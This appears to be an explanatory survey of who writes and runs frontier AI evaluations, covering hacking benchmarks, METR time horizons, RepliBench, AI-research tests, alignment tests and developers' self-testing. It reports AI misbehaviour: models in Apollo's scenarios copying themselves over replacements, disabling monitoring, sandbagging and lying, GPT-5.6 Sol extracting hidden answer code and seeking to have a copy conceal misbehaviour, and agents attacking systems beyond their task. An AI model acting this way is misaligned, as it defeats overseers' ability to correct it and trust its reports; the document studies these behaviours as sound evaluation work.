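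The runs also differed. Wang and colleagues obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic, gave that model an extra file of instructions, and used only Claude as its judge. For most other models they used both Claude and an OpenAI model as judges, and people settled the disagreements. In a check against 58 human verdicts, the OpenAI judge made no mistakes and Claude made two, both times accepting an attack that exploited the wrong flaw. At that rate, Claude would have wrongly passed about five of Mythos Preview's attacks, too few to erase its lead of 37.

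A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 ExploitGym tasks and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. But in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged the two similar at hacking, and their CyberGym scores were less than a point apart. Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. Some flaws probably are unusable, and nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym.

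### Private tests and simulated networks

The hacking chapter in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 consisted of Cybench and puzzles in five categories. None of these are among the capability tests in the September 2026 card. In that card, Anthropic uses two outside tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and two that its staff designed or helped design.

Anthropic developed one of these with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It uses crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model must turn one of them into a working attack on part of the browser, with some of the usual defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%), Mythos 5 in 221 and Claude Opus 5 in 131. Although the test is private, it now leaves almost as little room for higher scores as the public ones. The other test gives a model fully patched open-source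 programs and no hint about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 of roughly 830 targets, compared to 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

In a simulated network, unlike a single puzzle, the model has to work its way through several connected machines, as an intruder in a company would. Somebody has to build and maintain all of those machines. In Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), the company and its contractor Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, used both single puzzles and simulated networks. UK AISI also runs multi-step attack simulations, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Most such networks are private, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is an attempt at a public benchmark that uses them.

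These harder tests changed the widely held view that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked into why people had thought so. It found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were close to saturated, and that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. People revised their view once UK AISI and others tested the stronger version that Anthropic had released to selected organisations.

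OpenAI's most serious claim about hacking rests largely on its own tests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level, the first model it has put there. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a broad instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that test uses known flaws, so the score couldn't settle whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Outsiders can't repeat that work from the announcement, though OpenAI has good reason not to publish the flaws before they are fixed.

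ExploitGym, which academics designed, could still separate the best models in September 2026, when it showed Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5. But it depends on developers for access, and most of the other tests that distinguish recent models belong to developers, to firms such as Irregular, or to governments.

| Test | Who wrote it | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | New York University | 200 tasks | Competition puzzles |
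| Cybench | Stanford | 40 tasks | Competition puzzles |
| CVE-Bench | University of Illinois | 40 tasks | Known flaws in web applications |
| BountyBench | Group led by Cybench authors | 40 tasks | Known flaws in 31 projects |
| CyberGym | Berkeley | 1,507 tasks | Known flaws that OSS-Fuzz found |
| ExploitGym | Nine academics, seven company staff | 898 tasks | Known flaws in programs, Chrome and Linux |
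| ExploitBench | Lee and Brumley | 41 flaws | Known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic with Mozilla | 50 groups of crashes | Crashes that Claude found |
| "OSS-Fuzz" | Anthropic | About 830 targets | Repaired open-source programs |

### One name, several tests

Anthropic's perfect Cybench scores cover 35 of the 40 tasks. According to *Section 3*, technical constraints kept the company from running the other five. If Mythos Preview had failed all five, its score on Stanford's full set would have been 87.5%. Cybench would still be nearly saturated, but Mythos Preview could rank below a model that was tested on all 40. An accurate citation would say that Anthropic ran 35 tasks from Stanford's test.

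Anthropic also describes a smaller ExploitGym, with 869 tasks, 29 fewer than in the paper, perhaps because it used a later edition. Anthropic discloses that the model under test also served as its own judge, whereas the paper used two judges for most models. Comparing the new totals with the 157 in the paper therefore means comparing results from different task sets and different judging.

ExploitBench breaks an attack into 16 steps, which software checks automatically. Anthropic ran it with the agent software that Lee and Brumley supply and reported that Mythos 5.1 completed a full attack in 222 of 410 runs. The announcement of Astra's 100% doesn't include the number of runs or the exact measure, so the two results don't show that Astra was nearly twice as good. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the software flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it assembled 20 newer ones and called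 the set "ExploitBench - Internal Port". Astra beat its predecessor on that set too. OpenAI chose the flaws, ran the test and published the scores, so crediting Lee and Brumley with that result would make it look more independent than it is.

Readers could make a similar mistake about Anthropic's "OSS-Fuzz" test, because it shares its name with the Google service that supplies the programs. Google did not design the grading or test Claude.

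OpenAI has also adapted ExploitGym to test behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems while running ExploitGym. OpenAI then took some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These percentages measure how often a model strayed from its task, but a reader who sees them under ExploitGym's name could easily mistake them for a measure of hacking skill.

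## Who wrote the tests of autonomy, AI research ability and alignment

Outside evaluators wrote the main tests of whether a model can work on its own, while AI developers wrote most of the tests of whether it can do AI research. Both groups have written alignment tests. The three subjects are connected because a model that could do AI research unsupervised and also deceive its developer would be very hard to control.

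### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, produces the best-known measure of autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. All 26 authors did the work at METR, though the title page lists one at Anthropic and another at a company called Ohm Chip.

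The first edition had 170 tasks from three sets. METR's HCAST supplied 97 software tasks, METR's RE-Bench supplied seven research problems, and Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks for the paper. In one of these, the model picks a particular type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading program run 30 times faster. METR hired software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. Software scores the answers.

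METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people take, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts at half-hour tasks and in 20 of 100 at eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 over four doublings of task length, so each doubling halves them and β is 1. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 at one hour and even at two hours.

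| Time people take | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This imaginary model has a 50% horizon of two hours, although nobody gave it a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

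A horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, unlike much real work. METR also timed people who were new to each problem. When it tried some tasks from its own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour METR task may therefore take an experienced employee much less time.

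In fitting the curve, METR assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's public data. It found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's alternative curves better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

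### The readings for 2026

In January, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, an edition with 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Among older models, revising the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so METR's choice of tasks affected the apparent speed of progress as well as the individual scores.

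METR also moved the test to Inspect, free software written by UK AISI. Results that METR produces with Inspect are still METR's, since UK AISI supplied only the software.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few tasks are that long, and the best models complete most of them, so there is little evidence of the task length at which their success rate would fall to half. The human completion times are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

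When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that METR does not consider any of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. METR detected Sol exploiting faults in the test more often than any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

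Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects individual time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

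METR released a new edition on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, describes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a time horizon fitted to software tasks overstates how well models do work that a program can't check.

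Other organisations republish METR's figures far more often than they produce new ones. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so a reader who finds a time horizon there should credit METR with both the test and the result.

### RepliBench

UK AISI's RepliBench tests a narrower kind of autonomy, whether a model could spread copies of itself. ARC Evals had first tried to test this in 2023. Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and eight colleagues published RepliBench in April 2025. They divided the problem into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's trained parameters, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running.

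The set has 86 tasks in 20 families. Black and colleagues gave five models up to ten tries at each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a success rate above 50% in 15 families, or nine on only the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would keep running. A model that succeeds at most of the parts separately may not be able to do them in sequence, particularly while someone is trying to stop it. UK AISI both wrote the test and produced these scores, so the results are independent of the developers but come from a single organisation.

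### Public tests of AI research

METR's RE-Bench is the main outside test of whether a model can do AI research. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues, most of them at METR, published it in November 2024. It has only seven tasks, each designed to take a specialist about eight hours. In one, the model must speed up a program that trains a language model without changing the outcome. They compared AI agents with 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours in total. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32.

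Google DeepMind tests its own models with RE-Bench, which METR wrote. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it ran five of the seven tasks and left out two that need internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons. The model's best runs reached between 50% and 125% of the score of the best human solutions. METR's time-horizon suite also includes all seven tasks, so a good RE-Bench score and a long time horizon are not fully independent evidence.

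OpenAI wrote the two other widely used public sets. Jun Shern Chan, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues published MLE-bench in October 2024. They took 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and compared AI agents' entries with the human leaderboards. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. OpenAI released the code, and researchers at Google and Microsoft have since used the set to measure their own agents.

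PaperBench, which Giulio Starace, Oliver Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, is closer to research. A model must reproduce the findings of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without the original code. OpenAI wrote the marking scheme with each paper's authors, so people outside OpenAI helped decide what counted as success. The scheme has 8,316 requirements, which an AI judge checks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first tests, with 21.0%. OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour a competitor, which makes that ranking more credible than if its own model had won.

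MLE-bench and PaperBench test useful parts of research, but people have already solved every problem in them, and public solutions may be in a model's training data. Neither set tests whether a model can decide which questions are worth studying, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

### Developers' private measures

OpenAI built a harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 20 research and engineering problems that arose inside the company, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the relevant code and records and must work out what went wrong. OpenAI has also tested whether models can reproduce code changes that its employees had made. Outsiders can see the scores but can't attempt the problems or check the grading.

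In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's automated tests no longer left room for higher scores. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

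METR, a nonprofit, objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this answer could cover anything from no risk to nearly even odds. Five employees had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged people to rule the danger out. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it needed other evidence to reach that view, including its own tests and the model's record in public use.

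Staff estimates of their own productivity can also differ greatly from estimates for the whole company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that by October 2026, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

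Even that outside estimate used a measure that Anthropic maintains. The factor of 1.9 that thezvi compared with Anthropic's threshold is the growth in scores on the company's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR drew its conclusion from scores that Anthropic supplied, including those of unreleased models. Access to the company's data still let METR challenge its judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

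OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs in their own work. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these data show much shorter horizons than METR's chart and slower growth than forecasts based on it. OpenAI's horizon on internal tasks, measured at 80% success, rose far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. The comparison is valuable because real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the developers' data may be more realistic. But the tasks and success rates come from the developers, and outsiders can't check them, while they can partly check METR's test.

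The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June, reports no data from xAI on AI research ability.

### Why outsiders write so few of these tests

The best test of AI research ability is a problem that a leading company currently needs to solve. An unpublished solution can't be in the training data, and solving the problem would plainly matter. But outsiders usually don't know what those problems are. They also lack the company's code, past experiments and computing power, without which many of the problems make no sense. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says that most of the research happens inside the leading companies, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going.

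A company that shared such problems would also reveal its research plans to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave this reason for removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. There is also a safety reason not to publish what speeds up AI research, since doing so could help every developer go faster. A biology test can leave out the dangerous knowledge and still be useful, but it is harder to remove the secrets from an AI research problem and keep it realistic.

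Outsiders can base tests on their own research, as METR did when it asked models to design evaluations. METR's staff know what makes an evaluation useful, and they would otherwise do this work themselves. But designing evaluations is only a small part of AI research, and the test provides little evidence of whether a model could improve the training of its successor.

### Tests of deception and other misbehaviour

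Outside groups can write alignment tests without knowing a company's research secrets. They can give a model a job in a fictional office and watch what it does. Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and four colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research did this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the best-known work on strategic deception (misleading people to reach a goal).

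In one of Apollo's scenarios, a model with an assigned goal finds files showing that its developers intend to replace it with another model. Apollo records whether the model copies itself over the replacement and whether it lies when questioned. Other scenarios give the model a chance to switch off monitoring or to deliberately do badly on a test. Five of the six models schemed in at least one scenario. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent and kept up the deception in over 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. In many of the scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results are better evidence that models can scheme than of how often they would.

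OpenAI's system card for o1 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 include findings from tests that Apollo wrote and ran on models the developers supplied. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI wrote another set of tests together and used it to measure whether training could reduce covert misbehaviour. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved covertly in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards, though part of the drop may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. A citation of that result should name both organisations, because OpenAI helped to write the tests as well as supplying the model.

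MASK measures lying more directly. Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in March 2025, with Dan Hendrycks, one of the leaders of WMDP, as a co-author. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for instance by asking it to write publicity for a company with something to hide. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, which excludes honest mistakes. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

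MASK has over 1,500 examples, most of them public. xAI, which Hendrycks advises, included the test in its August 2025 safety framework. Outsiders wrote the test, but xAI runs it on its own models and set the limit itself, at a generous one lie in two answers.

Google DeepMind wrote its own tests of whether a model could deceive its overseers. Mary Phuong, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues described 16 of them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Five concern stealth, such as evading monitoring. The other 11 concern situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings and to use what it works out. Google DeepMind now uses these tests in its safety reports on Gemini. They measure ability rather than tendency, so they are strictly dangerous-capability evaluations, but they are meant to support the argument that a model that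 can't evade oversight is unlikely to do serious harm undetected, even if it is misaligned. Phuong and colleagues found no worrying level of either ability in the models of early 2025.

More recent models make that argument harder to rely on. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment in June 2026, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, a possibility that tests of outward behaviour alone could not rule out.

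Anthropic's Petri is a tool for producing tests, which complicates the question of who wrote them. Kai Fronsdal, Isha Gupta and colleagues released it as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model plays the users and tools while the model under test responds, and another scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic supplied 111 starting descriptions and used them to test 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best.

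UK AISI used an early version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whoever writes Petri's scenario descriptions writes much of the test, but Anthropic's default scoring rules may remain in place. A "Petri score" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names who wrote the scenarios and which model did the scoring. OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way of involving outsiders in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models.

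Of the tests described here, developers wrote most of those on AI research and none of the main ones on autonomy:

| Kind of author | Autonomy | AI research ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | None | MLE-bench, PaperBench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OpenAI); staff surveys (Anthropic) | Stealth and situational-awareness tests (Google DeepMind); Petri (Anthropic) |
| Nonprofit or specialist evaluator | Time-horizon suite (METR) | RE-Bench (mainly METR) | Scheming tests of 2024 (Apollo Research) |
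| Government institute | RepliBench (UK AISI) | None | Tests built with Petri (UK AISI) |
| Several kinds together | None | None | MASK (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI); covert-misbehaviour tests of 2025 (Apollo Research and OpenAI) |

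## How developers test their own models and report it

Whoever wrote a test, the developer often runs it on its own models and always decides what the score means for the release. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still took place inside the developers in November 2026, partly because a company that tests a model during training can fix its faults before release. The large developers follow a broadly similar procedure:

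1. The company's safety framework names a capability level that would require stronger safeguards.
2. An internal team picks tests that bear on that level.
3. The team runs them on several versions of the model, often including a helpful-only one.
4. It compares the scores with a threshold, if there is one.
5. Senior staff decide whether the model has reached the level, and so how the company may release it.

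### A biology decision with thresholds

Two levels in OpenAI's framework mattered for GPT-6 Astra in biology. A model is "High" if it could help novices with known threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the engineering without a person. Neither definition contains a number, which is normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and all 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe".

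OpenAI's team therefore had to turn the definition into something measurable. It reasoned that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind that people learn by doing the work and fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI chose four tests of that skill:

| Test for "High" | Who wrote it | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
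| ProtocolQA, open answers | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI, with hired scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

TroubleshootingBench is an example of a private test. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps significantly so that a model could not just recall it. The scientists wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, such as mixing a sample badly, and describes the failed result. The model must explain in its own words what went wrong and how to fix it. Other experts reviewed all 156 questions.

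Twelve more experts then took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score as its threshold. In a group of 12, that is roughly the score of the third-best person, so one unusually strong or weak participant could have moved the threshold. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI used 19 scientists, a larger but still small group.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High. The card gives a threshold for each test but no rule for combining them. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed, the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, are close to saturation, and it may retire them. Without them, Astra would have one pass and one fail. The label therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement as well as the scores.

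To test for the "Critical" level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. Dyno Therapeutics developed the first, in which the model predicts whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will package properly. The other three use unpublished laboratory results on how mutations change a human protein, which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, and how a virus and its bacterial host evolve together.

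| Test for "Critical" | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Virus and host evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI says it had difficulty setting thresholds for the last three tests and settled them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell far short of those three thresholds, so their exact values matter little, but it came fairly close to the threshold on virus packaging. The helpful-only version scored slightly better on two tests and worse on protein function, so a model without refusals doesn't always show the worst case.

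Two months later OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, although its scores on the tests for that level had fallen slightly, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had added more private tests by then. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results for it that they had not yet shared publicly. OpenAI calls this test exploratory. Its GPT-6.2 card separates the tests it used for decisions from those it labels "informational", so it helps to check which kind a score comes from before quoting it.

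### A biology decision without a threshold

Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic used judgement partly because Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests.

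Seven months later, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 (help with known weapons) but not CB-2 (help with novel ones). It said the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The decision therefore depended on the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, and readers need that model's card to judge it.

Anthropic published more evidence in November, when it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult projects. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended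 to misclassify minor variations on existing work as new ideas.

thezvi agreed with the decision and asked what higher number would have changed it. The estimate of time saved had nearly doubled without doing so. The feasibility score may matter more to Anthropic, but without a stated threshold nobody outside can predict when a later model will reach CB-2.

### A cyber decision

OpenAI's definition of the Critical level in hacking refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but does not specify how many systems or what counts as "hardened".

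In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. By September, it had decided that Astra was Critical.

For the September card, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two of its own. It retired CVE-Bench and its private set of hacking puzzles because models now scored too close to the maximum on them. It also distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given and instead used a 2024 flaw it remembered. On OpenAI's private version, which uses newer flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Those finds are better evidence for a Critical rating than any benchmark score, because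 the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws.

The assessment of the next model depends heavily on what counts as a "hardened" target. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI test on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, it found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

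OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical anyway, though someone with a stricter definition of "hardened" could have used the same results to argue for a lower rating. The choice had a commercial cost, because OpenAI tightened its restrictions and concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

Anthropic's own test, CVE Rediscovery, covers 1,829 published software flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Because the flaws were already public, some of that success could come from memory.

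Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies do not make clear who can make or veto such decisions. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Those scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so actual practice may be better or worse.

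### How well developers report their tests

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about a biology or chemistry benchmark. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors published it in August 2025. The items include how many questions the test has, which version of the model took it, how people scored, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

That October, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, McCaslin, Tom Reed and Luca Righetti applied STREAM to three of the most detailed system cards of spring 2025. The cards were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the reviewers usually judged each test separately, though only one made the first assessment for Gemini. All three then settled any disagreements, by vote if necessary. The companies' safety teams could object before the reviewers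 finalised the scores.

STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, so the reviewers gave their overall result out of 23. Their scores count criteria that a card met at least partly:

- OpenAI met 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.
- Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test.
- Google met at most 5 of 19.

The reviewers also found that a card combining the best reporting on each criterion from any of the cards would fully meet eight criteria, partly meet eight and miss seven. Companies could therefore improve a good deal just by copying each other. Besides leaving out sample questions, none of the three fully explained how testers had drawn out the model's abilities or what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

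All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, as had two researchers from SecureBio, which wrote several of the tests in the cards. This is a reason to treat STREAM as one group's view of good reporting, although the reviewers published their reasoning for each score. The scores also don't measure the quality of the tests, since a developer could score highly by describing a poor test in full.

The reviewers thought that reporting was improving, and the 2026 Astra card supports that. OpenAI gives the number of questions and a threshold for each of its four tests for "High", and the number of experts for three of them. But a reader still can't tell from these figures how many of the thresholds a model would have to miss for OpenAI to rate it lower.

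### The case against self-testing

Critics of self-testing object that a developer controls how the test is designed, how much effort goes into it and what the public learns. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low risk rating, and it can get one without falsifying anything.

Anthropic's change to its definition of CB-2 shows why it can matter that developers design their own tests. The definition used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors". According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic changed it to cover models that could functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, which is a harder threshold to reach, and described the change in its system card as a clarification. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the framework. A better understanding of the threat could justify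 a new definition. But Anthropic later used the same idea of substitution to explain why Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2, so it benefited from a harder threshold that it had written itself.

The objection about effort is that weak testing makes a model look safe. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, Astra's unadjusted score was below the threshold and rose above it only after staff identified the refusals and counted them as successes. A less careful team could have stopped at the unadjusted score. OpenAI did the extra work and published both scores, so the example supports the general objection but not a criticism of OpenAI.

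Selective disclosure is easier to find. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's statement that a security company found Mythos 5.2 unusually good at finding bugs, and that every other frontier model the company tried had missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Anthropic did not name the company, so readers can't ask it which other models it tried or how it tested them.

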